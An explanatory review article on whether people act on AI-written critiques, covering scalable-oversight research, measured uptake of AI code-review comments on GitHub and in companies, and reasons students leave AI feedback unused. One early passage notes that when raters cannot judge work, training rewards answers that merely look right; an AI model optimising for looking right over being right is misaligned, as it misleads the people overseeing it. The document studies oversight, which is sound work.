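# Human revisers acting on AI-written feedback

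## Judging a critique by what a person does with it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now comment on people's work as well as producing their own. A student submits an essay and gets back a list of weak points, or a developer proposes a change to a program and a model flags a line that could fail. AI researchers use the word "critique" for a model's comments that point out flaws in a draft or suggest changes. The reviser is the person who receives the critique and decides what to change. One question is whether the critique makes the revised work better. People who build these models also want to know whether improvement in the revised work can be used to measure how good the critique was.

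### Why models write critiques

Research on critiques grew out of a problem in training. Developers shape chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind of answer they rate highly. When raters can't tell good work from bad, because the program is long or the subject specialised, training rewards answers that merely look right.

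*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed getting round this by giving the rater an assistant, a model trained on a simpler job. One of its hypothetical examples is an AI-written fantasy novel. Judging the novel means reading all of it, so a second model summarises the plot, checks the grammar and reports on how the characters develop, and the person uses those notes to judge it. The proposal assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, and that people can judge the assistant's narrow job even where they could not judge the whole task.

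Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried a simple version of this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained models to write critiques of short summaries, and labelers who saw those critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers working alone. The researchers also had models revise their own summaries with and without a critique, and compared the results.

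McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code. Contractors reviewing a program started from comments by a model called CriticGPT and could keep, edit or delete them. Researchers call this line of work scalable oversight, or amplified oversight. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe the challenge as combining people and AI to supervise AI systems "even as they surpass human expert performance".

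### How improvement became a test

Judging which of two critiques is better is surprisingly hard. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a buggy program with two critiques. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other lists two quibbles and gets nothing wrong. So they had contractors rate several features separately, including whether the critique caught a known bug and whether it invented any.

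Other benchmarks check only whether the critic correctly judges the solution right or wrong. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, object that a model can reach the correct verdict with an analysis that doesn't help anyone fix the solution. They score the critique by the correction that follows it, which they call "closed-loop" evaluation. *EnGRICH* (2026) compares critiques with reference critiques and adds a revision test, because the comparison does not fully capture whether a critique contains anything to act on.

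In these tests a model does the revising, even in some work on school essays. Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, had small language models stand in for students and measured the gains with a trained essay scorer. Such revisers are cheap to run and always take in the critique. But the original plan was to help people, and a person can stop reading, argue with a good comment, or follow a bad one because it sounded confident. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, observe that most evaluations of AI-written feedback rely on expert ratings or automated analysis of the comments and don't measure what students did with them.

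### Three settings

Lu and colleagues worked in an introductory economics course. One assignment described a growing taste for oat milk and asked students to analyse a policy such as a price floor for almond milk. One student wrote only about the oat milk market. The student received a model-written comment with questions about how consumers see almond milk relative to other milks and how that might affect the market. The comment didn't say that the two milks are substitutes, so the student still had to work that out.

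Developers usually get feedback on code through a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that someone reviews before merging it. Suppose a developer submits the function that McAleese and colleagues use as their illustration. It opens a file for the user but must refuse anything outside a folder called "/safedir", so it checks that the path starts with those characters. CriticGPT correctly comments that a similarly named folder would pass the check, as would a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another location. It then suggests comparing the paths with a different library function. That function would block the similarly named folder, but it only compares the text of the paths, so a developer who pasted in the fix without also resolving links first would still let symbolic links through.

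The third setting is a professional's manuscript or review. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes a hypothetical assistant that reads a research paper and checks whether the researchers ran the experiments correctly and whether the write-up is clear and reflects the results. Suppose a medical researcher's draft abstract claims a drug "prevents" relapse when the trial followed patients for six months, and a model comments that the claim goes beyond the data. The researcher knows the field far better than most students know economics, and may have reasons for the wording that the model has no access to. A referee who asks a model to comment on a draft review is in much the same position.

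### From delivery to a better text

A critique has to pass through several stages before it improves a text. Somebody or something first has to *deliver* the comment about almond milk, for example. In Lu and colleagues' course, a teaching assistant adopts, edits or dismisses each suggestion, which makes it AI-mediated feedback, and some suggestions never reach the student. The student then has to *read* the comment and *judge* whether the essay really leaves out almond milk and whether that matters for the grade or the argument. She may then *act* on it, perhaps by going back to her lecture notes. After that the *text changes*, perhaps with a new paragraph on substitutes. The *text gets better* only if that paragraph gets the economics right and the essay is still coherent.

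Modest losses at each stage add up. If, hypothetically, 80% of comments survived each of the five steps after delivery, only about a third of the delivered comments would lead to a better text (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). It is therefore hard to tell from a low final gain alone where the comments were lost.

A developer can act on a comment without changing the pull request, by opening a separate task or explaining why the line is safe. Whether that counts as uptake depends on the definition. A comment can also send a writer back to her draft, where she fixes something the comment never mentioned and so improves the text without following any advice.

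Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* that when a model does the revising, the quality of the final text does not show whether the critique helped. A capable reviser may improve the text while ignoring the feedback, and sound feedback may fail because the reviser cannot carry it out. Their scoring method checks whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the reviser follows it, and whether the aspect it addressed improves.

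### Accepting and rejecting, sound and flawed

At the judging stage the reviser can go wrong in two ways, and a two-by-two table separates them.

| | The comment is sound | The comment is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviser accepts it** | Useful acceptance ("correct adherence") | Over-trust ("detrimental adherence") |
| **The reviser rejects it** | Under-use ("detrimental overriding") | Correct rejection ("corrective overriding") |

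The names in quotation marks come from research on people who take a model's advice when making decisions. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) applies them to people judging used-car prices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews this literature and describes the two errors as over-reliance and under-reliance. A good reviser needs discrimination, which is the acceptance rate for sound comments minus the rate for flawed ones.

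Mishra and colleagues note that the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from discriminating better. Suppose an essay gets ten comments, eight sound and two flawed, and each sound change adds a point while each flawed one takes a point off. A student who accepts everything gains six points, and so does a student who accepts six of the sound comments and neither of the flawed ones. Discrimination, the acceptance rate for sound comments minus the rate for flawed ones, is zero for the first student and 75 percentage points for the second. The difference matters if the critic gets worse. With five flawed comments in ten, the first student would gain nothing, while the second, accepting at the same rates, would gain almost four points on average.

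Filling in the table for real revisers requires knowing which comments are sound, and the reviser's own verdict can't settle that. Saunders and colleagues faced this problem because a labeler who accepts a critique may have found a real flaw in a poor summary or fallen for a misleading critique of a good one. They therefore had writers plant a flaw and write the critique that would expose it. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, planted the flaws in the advice instead. Each student in their experiment received eight suggestions on a draft proposal, four sound and four with a known defect, such as a theory backed by fictitious references.

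Under-use, or rejecting feedback that should have been accepted, is harder to establish because the rejected comment must be right and must also be one that would have helped. Tao and colleagues point out that whether a sound suggestion helps may depend on what the student is trying to do. Correct rejection is also hard to interpret, because a student who turns down a fictitious reference because adding citations is a nuisance is counted the same as one who looked it up.

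Acceptance is also weak evidence of influence, because the person may already have held the view. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) separates agreeing with a model from relying on it for this reason. Decision experiments deal with the problem by recording a first answer before the advice arrives. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), for instance, counts over-reliance only when the person starts out right, receives wrong advice and switches. Revision rarely provides an equivalent first answer, because the draft doesn't show what the writer was already about to fix.

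### Five premises

Under this test, a critique counts as good if the person's text improved after they received it, and poor if it did not. Both judgments depend on the following five premises, and the evidence below bears on each in turn.

1. **The reviser engages with the critique.** If nobody opens a comment, an excellent one and a useless one get the same score. A model used as a reviser receives the critique as part of its input, so this problem hardly arises there. With people, a zero may be a fact about the critique, or about the deadline, or about where the comments appeared on the screen.

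2. **The reviser's acceptance tracks correctness.** Critics make things up: McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. A trusting reviser passes such errors into the text, where a competent judge can at least find them. A discerning reviser throws them out, which is good for the text but makes a careless critic look better than it is. So even a fair measurement of improvement is a measurement of critic and reviser together.

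3. **The changes reach what matters.** Feedback that is easy to follow may, as Kim and colleagues observe, produce only superficial edits or go after low-priority problems, while feedback on a real weakness may be too abstract for the reviser to use. A student can act on every comment about commas and leave the missing almond milk market exactly as it was. This premise also depends on who revises, because a comment that an experienced economist could turn into a better argument might leave a first-year student stuck.

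4. **The gain exceeds what the person would have achieved without the critique.** People improve drafts by looking at them again. If an essay scores 60 as a draft and 70 after a critique, the apparent gain is 10. If the same student would have reached 68 alone, the quality gain is 2. Written out, it is the quality of the revision with the critique minus the quality of the revision without it, and the draft's own score drops out.

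Researchers who work with model revisers have had the same problem. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) compares attempts guided by a critic with fresh attempts that had no critique and the same computing budget. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful, since a vague comment may not have helped the model reach a correct answer. Tang and colleagues had to guard against models that ignored the critique and solved the problem from scratch. The comparison is easy with models because a researcher can run the same model twice from the same draft. A person remembers the first attempt, so a trial with people needs a comparable group that revises without the critique.

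5. **The judge of quality is independent of the critic.** If one model writes the comments and then grades the revisions, a text that followed the comments may score well because it now matches that model's tastes. A shared rubric can do the same in a milder form. Kim and colleagues' judge reads the critique next to the revision, which makes sense for tracing credit, but a judge of plain quality should not know which texts had a critique behind them. Independence is hardest to secure in just the cases that prompted the research, where people could not easily check the work alone. Tang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by choosing mathematics and multiple-choice tasks with known answers. Essays and manuscripts have no answer key, so somebody has to grade them, and that person may need the very help that critiques are supposed to provide.

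## Uptake and how it is counted

Of the five premises, the reviser's engagement is the easiest to check, because acting on a comment usually leaves a trace. The uptake rate is the number of feedback items the reviser acted on, divided by the total number of items. A researcher has to define each of these terms before calculating the rate. An item could be a whole review, a single comment, or one of several suggestions inside a comment. Acting on an item could mean anything from pressing a button to fixing a fault. The total could include every comment the model posted, only those that somebody opened, or only those that contained a specific request.

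Most of the evidence comes from code review, where the platform stores each comment, the lines it refers to, the replies and every later version of the file. Essay researchers usually have just two drafts and some comments, so they have to work out which comment, if any, prompted each changed sentence.

### What counts as acting

The simplest way to measure uptake is to count how often developers click to apply the suggested edits that many review tools attach to comments. According to a Google figure cited in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026), developers addressed 7.5% of all reviewers' comments by applying an edit that a model had suggested. A click is good evidence that the suggested text went into the code, but counting clicks leaves out developers who agreed with a comment and typed a better fix by hand.

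Platforms also have a button that marks a discussion as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of comments written by AI agents, treats a comment as useful if a human reviewer resolved it. After the researchers removed threads that only an AI agent had resolved, 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) were useful by that definition. But people can also resolve a thread to tidy the page after deciding to change nothing.

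Some researchers count a comment as accepted if the developer's reply agrees with it ("fixed in new commit"). Others ignore what people say and look for a later edit, either anywhere in the file or on the lines the comment pointed to. The strictest method is to count only later edits that fix the problem the comment raised, which requires someone to read the code.

Alenezi describes an example in which these measures give different results. A reviewer points out that the function parse_quantity accepts the input −3, though it should accept only positive numbers. The developer first reformats the code, which changes only the commented line. In the second version he adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In the third he moves the check into a separate helper function and corrects it, but in the fourth a change to the helper lets zero through again. Someone counting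 altered lines would record uptake at the reformatting. Someone testing only the reviewer's example, −3, would record a fix in the second version and in every version after it. The fault was fully fixed only in the third version.

Alenezi tested line-based counting on 441 revision histories built from small Python programs, checking every version for the original fault. The rule that a problem is resolved once the commented line changes wrongly marked 460 of the 631 versions that still contained the fault (73%) as fixed. It also missed the fix in 41 versions where the fix added code around an unchanged line. Because the histories are synthetic and Alenezi chose how many would contain cosmetic edits, 73% is not an estimate of the error rate on real projects.

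Tests don't settle every case either. Alenezi had two independently written sets of tests for the same comments, and they gave different results for 7% of the versions. The differences were mostly in three kinds of program where it was unclear from the comment what the reviewer wanted, for instance whether an email address with a "dotted domain" may end in a dot.

Whether a pull request gets merged is a much coarser outcome. Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, compared pull requests that AI coding agents had written. They found that 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from AI tools were merged, against 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. These merge rates don't measure uptake, since a developer can merge after ignoring every comment, or abandon a pull request because a comment was right.

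### Reading the comment, then the code

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, tried to count real fixes on a large scale. They started with more than 22,000 comments that 16 AI review tools for GitHub had posted in 178 projects. They kept only comments on merged pull requests, only those in English, and only the first comment in each thread. The language filter removed about three quarters of the comments left at that point, many of them in Korean. Only four tools still had enough comments to analyse. For comparison, the researchers collected comments by human reviewers from the same 51 projects over the same period. The final set had 5,652 comments, 4,486 from AI tools and 1,166 from people.

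Their method has two stages. In the first, a comment is judged "valid" if it contains a specific suggestion that a developer could act on. "Amazing!" contains no suggestion, and "Suggest to test thoroughly" is too general for anyone to check. In the second, the evaluator compares the file the reviewer saw with the merged version and judges whether the developer carried out all, some or none of the comment's suggestions. A fourth label covers cases where it was impossible to tell, for example because the developer had deleted the file. A comment counts as addressed if the developer fully carried out at least one of its suggestions.

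The researchers first did this by hand for 150 comments. Two authors used nine of these to agree on guidelines, then one author and an outside graduate student independently labelled the other 141. A third researcher settled the differences. The two labellers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the level expected by chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.67 for tools that comment on a whole file, 0.73 for tools that comment on particular lines and 0.76 for human comments. At these levels of agreement, careful people still disagree fairly often about whether a developer did what a comment asked.

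Two OpenAI models then labelled the full set, GPT-4.1 for stage one and o3-mini for stage two. On the hand-labelled comments, they separated addressed from unaddressed with 91.5% accuracy. Sun and colleagues put the accuracy for the whole set at 97%, but they did so by assuming that every comment on a file nobody touched again went unaddressed. Those comments make up 65% of the total. The assumption is wrong when a developer fixed the problem in a different file or in a later pull request. When the researchers read 50 developers' replies to unaddressed comments, five said they intended to apply the suggestion later. Such cases make the measured uptake a little too low. Keeping only merged pull requests raises it, at least for the most widely used tool, ChatGPT-CodeReview. Developers addressed 4.2% of its comments on merged pull requests, compared with 3.0% on abandoned ones.

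"Valid" here means specific and actionable, and nobody checked whether the comments were correct. A reviser who left a comment unaddressed may therefore have failed to use good feedback or rightly rejected bad feedback. A comment counted as "addressed" did not necessarily cause the change.

### One set of comments, several rates

The tool with the highest uptake in the study was CodeRabbit's GitHub reviewer, which ran almost entirely on GPT-4 models. The same 713 comments give very different uptake rates depending on which comments are counted in the numerator and the denominator. The numbers of addressed and valid comments in the table were calculated from the percentages that Sun and colleagues published.

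| | CodeRabbit's tool | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 713 | 1,166 |
| File later altered in some way | 337 (47%) | 1,070 (92%) |
| Addressed, out of all comments | 137 (19.2%) | about 700 (60%) |
| Addressed, out of comments on altered files | 41% | 65% |
| Addressed, out of valid comments | 137 of 550 (25%) | about 700 of 938 (75%) |

Both 47% and 19% are truthful figures for uptake, so a company could advertise the first and a sceptic could quote the second. Excluding the 16 valid comments whose outcome was unclear raises the 25% figure to 25.7%. The paper's discussion wrongly describes the 60% and 19.2% as shares of valid comments, but according to the counts they are shares of all comments.

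The choice of numerator also changes how the tool compares with people. Human comments do about twice as well as the tool's when any later edit to the file counts, and about three times as well by the stricter measure. Files change during review for many reasons, so counting any edit credits comments with changes they may not have caused. Among human comments on files that later changed, about a third went unaddressed.

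Developers addressed a much smaller share of comments from the other three tools: 6.5% for ai-codereviewer, 4.2% for ChatGPT-CodeReview and 0.9% for code-review-gpt. Lack of specificity doesn't explain the low rate for ai-codereviewer, since 94% of its comments were valid, compared with 80% of human reviewers' comments.

People don't act on everything a colleague writes either, so a human baseline helps. The gap is fairly consistent in studies that count changes to the code. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 16.6% of agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. Differences in comment quality don't explain the whole gap, because a human reviewer often has a say in whether the code gets merged. In Chowdhury and Ferdous's data, AI tools reviewing alone only left comments and never formally approved a pull request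 or requested changes, so developers could ignore them without consequence.

Human reviewers and AI tools also comment on different people's work. In Sun and colleagues' data, 79% of valid human comments went to contributors with few earlier commits (saved sets of changes), whereas the tools commented on everyone's work. This difference doesn't explain much of the gap in uptake, because among contributors with 30 or fewer earlier commits, developers addressed 80% of valid human comments and 16% of valid AI comments.

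### What the replies leave out

CodeRabbit later built a more elaborate reviewer, an agent that maps how the parts of a project depend on each other and runs other checking programs before it comments. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, collected 31,073 of its comments, together with the developers' replies, from 239 projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They labelled 297 of the pairs by hand, and GPT-5.1 labelled the rest from the text of the comment and reply, with a kappa of 0.74 against the human labels. By this count, developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The remaining 7.3% led to a discussion with a colleague.

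These percentages leave out comments that drew no reply. CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 opening comments in the 239 projects, and Lin and colleagues excluded the 301,620 that nobody answered, so the 36.4% applies to about 9% of the comments. Comments with an accepting reply make up 3.4% of everything posted, but that isn't the uptake rate either, because a developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code without replying. The study provides no way to tell how many did this. A guess would be an unsafe basis for correcting the rate in either direction. People who disagree may feel they owe an explanation, which would inflate the rejections, but people who find the tool useless may not answer at all.

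The labelling rules also make rejection a more likely label. GPT-5.1 could label a reply a discussion only if the developer had tagged another person in it. Any other reply that didn't agree with the comment counted as a rejection, so a reply that only asked CodeRabbit what it meant would count as one. However, opening a ticket to deal with the problem later counted as acceptance, even though the pull request didn't change.

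A developer's first reply can also be a misleading sign of whether he will use the feedback. Sun and colleagues describe an exchange in which CodeRabbit's earlier tool suggested that a test should also check the first and last timestamps of some data after downsampling, which thins the data out. The developer refused, saying that downsampling naturally drops points. The tool restated its concern, and he objected that an exact comparison would fail because of rounding. It then proposed a looser check, which he added to the code. Labelling his first reply would have recorded a rejection, even though comparing the files would have shown uptake.

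Lin and colleagues also classified the reasons behind the 17,500 rejections. The most common reason, at 43.3%, was that the comment described a problem that didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop in code that loads successive pages, and the developer explained that the server decides whether there is a next page. In 23.7% of rejections, the developer had knowingly chosen a less than ideal solution, such as leaving out error handling in a prototype, and in 18.3% the developer preferred their own way of writing the code. Another 10% of the rejected comments fell outside the purpose of the pull request, and 4.7% raised something the developer had already dealt with. These reasons are the developers' own accounts, and nobody checked whether they were right.

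Acceptance rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years. Better models could explain the rise, since CodeRabbit changed its models during that time. It could also reflect a change in which projects used the tool or in who replied.

### Company figures

Several companies have published figures for their own tools. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer built at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, by fine-tuning the company's Doubao-Pro-32K-0828 model. Google's AutoCommenter, discussed in *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), flags violations of the company's written best-practice documents. Atlassian's Rovo Dev agent comments on pull requests, but the company doesn't name the model behind it. Meta's MetaMateCR instead takes a review comment and writes code to address it, and the version in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments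 at Scale* (2025) used GPT-4o. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covers a 2024 deployment of a review bot, and Alenezi places that deployment at Beko.

| Tool | What had to happen | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, BitsAI-CR | Any edit to the flagged lines | Comments on Go code that developers saw in a one-week window | 26.7% |
| Google, AutoCommenter | Comment resolved (estimate) | Comments on best-practice violations | Near 40% |
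| Atlassian, Rovo Dev | A code change that resolves the comment | Comments on readability, bugs or maintainability; total not spelled out | 36–43% |
| Meta, MetaMateCR | Author accepts the model's patch | All actionable review comments | 10.5% |
| Meta, MetaMateCR | Author accepts the model's patch | Patches shown to authors | 21.2% |
| Beko, CodeReviewBot | Comment "accepted and implemented" | The bot's comments | 73.8% |

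The rates in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the tools. Meta's two rates describe the same system, and together they imply that authors saw a patch for only about half of the actionable comments. Both measure uptake of repairs rather than critiques, because authors accept or reject a patch. The Beko figure is by far the highest, but Alenezi reports it as the share of comments that developers *resolved*, and a developer can resolve a comment thread without changing the code. In the same deployment, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, though it fell in one of the projects.

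ByteDance's measure, which Sun, Xu and colleagues call the Outdated Rate, is the most clearly documented. They acknowledge that an edit to a flagged line doesn't prove that the developer was responding to the comment. The measure leaves out comments that nobody saw, which is reasonable for testing whether comments persuade people who read them, but it wouldn't show that a tool's comments were going unopened. Human reviewers at ByteDance score 35–46% on the same measure, so the gap between tool and people looks far smaller than on GitHub. Part of the reason may be that the measure credits both with unrelated edits.

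The Outdated Rate for BitsAI-CR stayed near 15% for ten weeks, even as the share of its comments that were correct went up. The rate later rose from about 20% to 26.7% after the team began removing rules whose comments scored poorly on correctness and on the Outdated Rate. So some of the gain came from no longer commenting on subjects that developers ignore.

Other companies publish less. In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub says it tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions and whether developers resolve flagged issues before merging, but it gives no rate for either. It reports that 71% of Copilot's reviews contain actionable feedback, but this measures only how often the tool comments. Atlassian found that developers were less likely to resolve comments on design within the same pull request, which it attributes to the broader changes and longer discussion they often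 need. The software analytics firm Jellyfish, in *The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, estimated that people responded to 56% of AI reviews and that 18% seemed to lead to a change. The 18% is close to the 19.2% that Sun and colleagues found for CodeRabbit's GitHub tool, but they counted comments and Jellyfish counted reviews, so the match may be a coincidence.

Nearly all these numbers come from older models. The four tools in Sun and colleagues' analysis used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, and the newest CodeRabbit comments date from September 2025. Developers may well act on comments from current models more often, but we can't tell from these figures how much more often.

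### Which comments people act on

Sun and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict whether developers had addressed each of 3,879 valid comments. The model used 36 features, such as the comment's length and the author's experience, and they examined which features most influenced its predictions. They note that this method finds associations, and that establishing causes would require controlled experiments or interviews.

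Code in a comment was among the factors most clearly associated with uptake. Developers addressed 4.2% of AI comments that contained no code and 23.2% of those that were more than half code. For human comments, the figures were 71% and 90%. The researchers suggest that developers can copy and paste a concrete solution with little effort. It may also be that reviewers, human or model, can supply code only for problems with a short, obvious fix.

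The evidence that short comments do better is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. The correlation between length and the model's prediction was −0.24, and the researchers treat only values beyond 0.3 as meaningful. Length isn't among the ten most important features when they analyse AI comments alone.

Developers also addressed a larger share of comments when one of them had requested the review, typically by adding a label to the pull request, than when the tool ran automatically. The rates were 12.8% and 6.8% for ChatGPT-CodeReview, and 22.2% and 0.5% for code-review-gpt, though the 22.2% is only four of 18 comments. Across all the tools, only 104 comments came from requested reviews, and the overall difference (14.4% against 9.0%) was not statistically significant. Developers who request a review presumably want one, so it's hard to say how much the trigger itself contributes.

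Developers addressed comments on specific lines more often than comments on whole files, but four tools are too few to separate this factor from the tools' other differences. The two tools that comment on particular lines had 19.2% and 6.5% of their comments addressed, against 4.2% and 0.9% for the two that comment on whole files. The prompts also differed. CodeRabbit's tool gave its model more than 400 words of instructions, including one to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview's prompt was a short, generic request for a brief review. The model mattered too. Developers addressed 16.4% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's valid comments when it ran on GPT-4 models, against 5.5% with GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 figure is more than double the 7.1% for ai-codereviewer, which also used GPT-4 models but attached its comments to lines.

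Uptake also varies with the subject of the comment. At ByteDance the Outdated Rate was 41% for comments on data formats and conversions, 32% for spelling errors and 19% for "magic numbers", which are numbers in the code with no name to explain them. BitsAI-CR once flagged the number 100 in a piece of code, following Go's coding standards, and the developer responded with a dislike.

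## Why sound feedback goes unused

The developer who disliked BitsAI-CR's comment about the number 100 recorded his opinion. Unused feedback usually leaves no such record, and writers can leave a draft unchanged for different reasons. Suppose a model tells an economics student that her essay ignores the market for almond milk. She might hand in the same text because she never opened the comment. She might also have read it, checked her essay and rightly changed nothing because the fourth paragraph already covers almond milk. Or the essay might really lack that paragraph, and she skipped the advice because it was late or she couldn't tell what to change.

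Under-use means skipping advice the student needed. A student who never opens a comment may or may not be under-using feedback, since she loses nothing by missing bad advice. Most of the available figures cover only what the reviser did, not whether the comment was sound.

Evidence about the reviser is getting better. Meyer, Jansen and Fleckenstein (2025), in *Nonengagement and unsuccessful engagement with feedback in lower secondary education*, separate students who don't engage with feedback from students who engage without success. Höft, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *On the role of engagement in automated feedback effectiveness*, use keystroke logs, which record students' typing. A log can show that a student worked on a new paragraph for ten minutes and then deleted it, which nobody would see by comparing the two drafts. It doesn't show whether the comment was worth that time.

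### Half the students changed nothing

Jansen, Horbach and Meyer (2025), in *Feedback from Generative AI*, analysed an educational technology company's data on 14,236 students in grades 1 to 12 who received feedback from a generative model. The 655 writing tasks were ordinary schoolwork set by teachers. Around half of the students did not change a single character after the feedback. An opinion article, *Stop perfecting the feedback, start supporting the uptake* (2026), gives the count as 6,889 students (48%) on the German platform FelloFish and adds that some of the others made only minor changes.

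The share was similar across grade levels, task types and feedback characteristics. It also falls inside the range Jansen and colleagues cite from earlier research, in which 20% to 71% of students who received feedback did not revise. That research covered only a few grade levels, with writing tasks that had little to do with regular teaching. The range is so wide that we can't tell from the new figure whether students ignore feedback from generative models more than they ignored feedback from older sources.

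The 48% is a share of students, so it can't be compared directly with the code review rates, which are shares of comments. It probably understates how much feedback went unused, because a student who corrected one comma counts as having revised, even if no comment mentioned the comma. Jansen and colleagues want researchers to routinely report the share of engaged students. This would be useful in trials because students who change nothing dilute the average effect.

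### No reason to revise

Perhaps the students had no reason to change anything. *Stop perfecting the feedback* takes roughly this view, and suggests that teachers often hand over AI feedback with no discussion and no further use for the revised text. It points out that students also failed to use teachers' comments long before AI, and that researchers saw similar patterns with Criterion, an older automated essay tool. Jansen and colleagues' results fit this explanation. If about half the students do nothing regardless of the task or what the feedback looks like, the cause may lie in how classes use feedback. But the comments all came from one company's product, and may have differed too little to matter.

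University students behave similarly. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, studied a platform on which students write multiple-choice questions, worked examples and other study materials for their classmates. In one cohort, students received a model's comments on a draft and could revise it or go straight on to assess their own work. Students went straight on in 78.6% of the moves away from the comments. These students rated their confidence at 4.13 out of 5 on average, and other students later gave their materials the same average score. They may have moved on because they had little to gain from rewriting work that they and their classmates thought was good, but the researchers didn't ask them why.

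Some students only want the score. In a course described in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025), most students engaged with an AI reviewer shallowly or not at all, and they tended to treat it as a way to score drafts against the rubric. Five students submitted a draft once, received feedback and never ran another review.

Dislike of the feedback seems a less likely cause. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) collected 2,988 appraisals from 283 Estonian bachelor students, who had to obtain AI feedback on their essays and then assess it. Only about a tenth found it unhelpful. But these were university students who had been asked to think about the feedback, and schoolchildren on FelloFish may have felt differently.

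### Too much feedback

Feedback may go unused because there is too much of it, since a model can produce ten comments as easily as two. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, cite research in which data science students found AI feedback helpful, but excessive detail could add to their mental load and distract them from the task. In their own study, 117 teachers could edit a model's feedback before students saw it. The teachers sent 78% of 1,349 messages unchanged. The messages they edited were longer to begin with, at 48 words against 42 on average, and the teachers cut them to 41.

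Teachers think some AI feedback is too long, but the difference is about seven words, and that doesn't show that students would have ignored the longer version. The other evidence is mixed. Long review comments were only weakly associated with lower uptake among developers. In the economics course, teaching assistants wrote more comprehensive feedback when FeedbackWriter suggested comments to them, and Lu and colleagues found that students' revisions improved. Testing the explanation properly would require varying the number of comments while keeping their quality the same, which none of these studies did.

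### Distrust of the source

Students may also discount a comment because a machine wrote it. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Nazaretsky and colleagues had students rate real human and AI feedback, then told them which was which and had them rate the same feedback again. Ratings of the AI feedback then fell, especially for genuineness, and students judged the human providers more credible.

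Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues (2025) describe several related experiments in *AI, Expert or Peer?*. In one, Mertens and colleagues randomly assigned labels to model-written messages. Teachers rated the messages labelled as AI less credible, useful and fair, and 73% preferred the version attributed to a teacher. But in a study by other researchers, students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's, and in another, second-language writers who believed their feedback came from an automated system wrote better than those who believed it came from a teacher.

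These are mostly ratings, and a person can rate a comment poorly and still follow it. Jacobsen and colleagues measured both. They gave 273 trainee teachers in Germany a flawed learning goal for a mathematics lesson: students should "recognise a right-angled triangle and understand the Pythagorean theorem". It had three mistakes, including packing several goals into one sentence. Each participant received one of 30 feedback messages at random, ten by experts, ten by fellow students and ten by a model. Without being told the source, participants guessed who had written the message, rated it and rewrote the goal.

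The revisers correctly identified the model's messages only 36% of the time, when picking at random among three sources would give 33%. They rated the model's feedback higher when they thought a person had written it, but their beliefs about the author were not associated with how much of the advice they used. Only the quality of the message, as coded by the researchers, was significantly associated with uptake. Uptake was highest for the model's messages, at 52%.

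This is the best evidence here that distrust lowers ratings of feedback more than it lowers use, but the study made the feedback easy to act on. Participants were revising somebody else's sentence, so they had no pride in the original, and they couldn't quietly skip the task because it was part of the study. They also formed their own beliefs about the source from the messages, rather than being assigned them by the researchers.

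In the MIT Media Lab project *Same Feedback, Different Source*, learners rated AI feedback as highly useful but put significantly less effort into their work. Believing that a human was present raised effort even when the content was equivalent. According to the project page, outcomes were worse when learners didn't believe the claim that a human was involved. Perhaps students work harder when they think someone might notice. If so, a student could think a model's comments excellent and still not revise.

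FE News' *AI or Teacher Feedback* reports that, in a survey of 6,960 students at four Australian universities, 49.7% said they used generative AI to get feedback, even though students trusted their teachers more.

### Rejecting comments without knowing who wrote them

Students who did not know the source of feedback on their academic writing rejected more than 40% of the AI feedback and less than 20% of their instructors' feedback. The FeedbackWriter paper cites these figures from *Can ChatGPT effectively complement teacher assessment of undergraduate students' academic writing?* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study by a different group.

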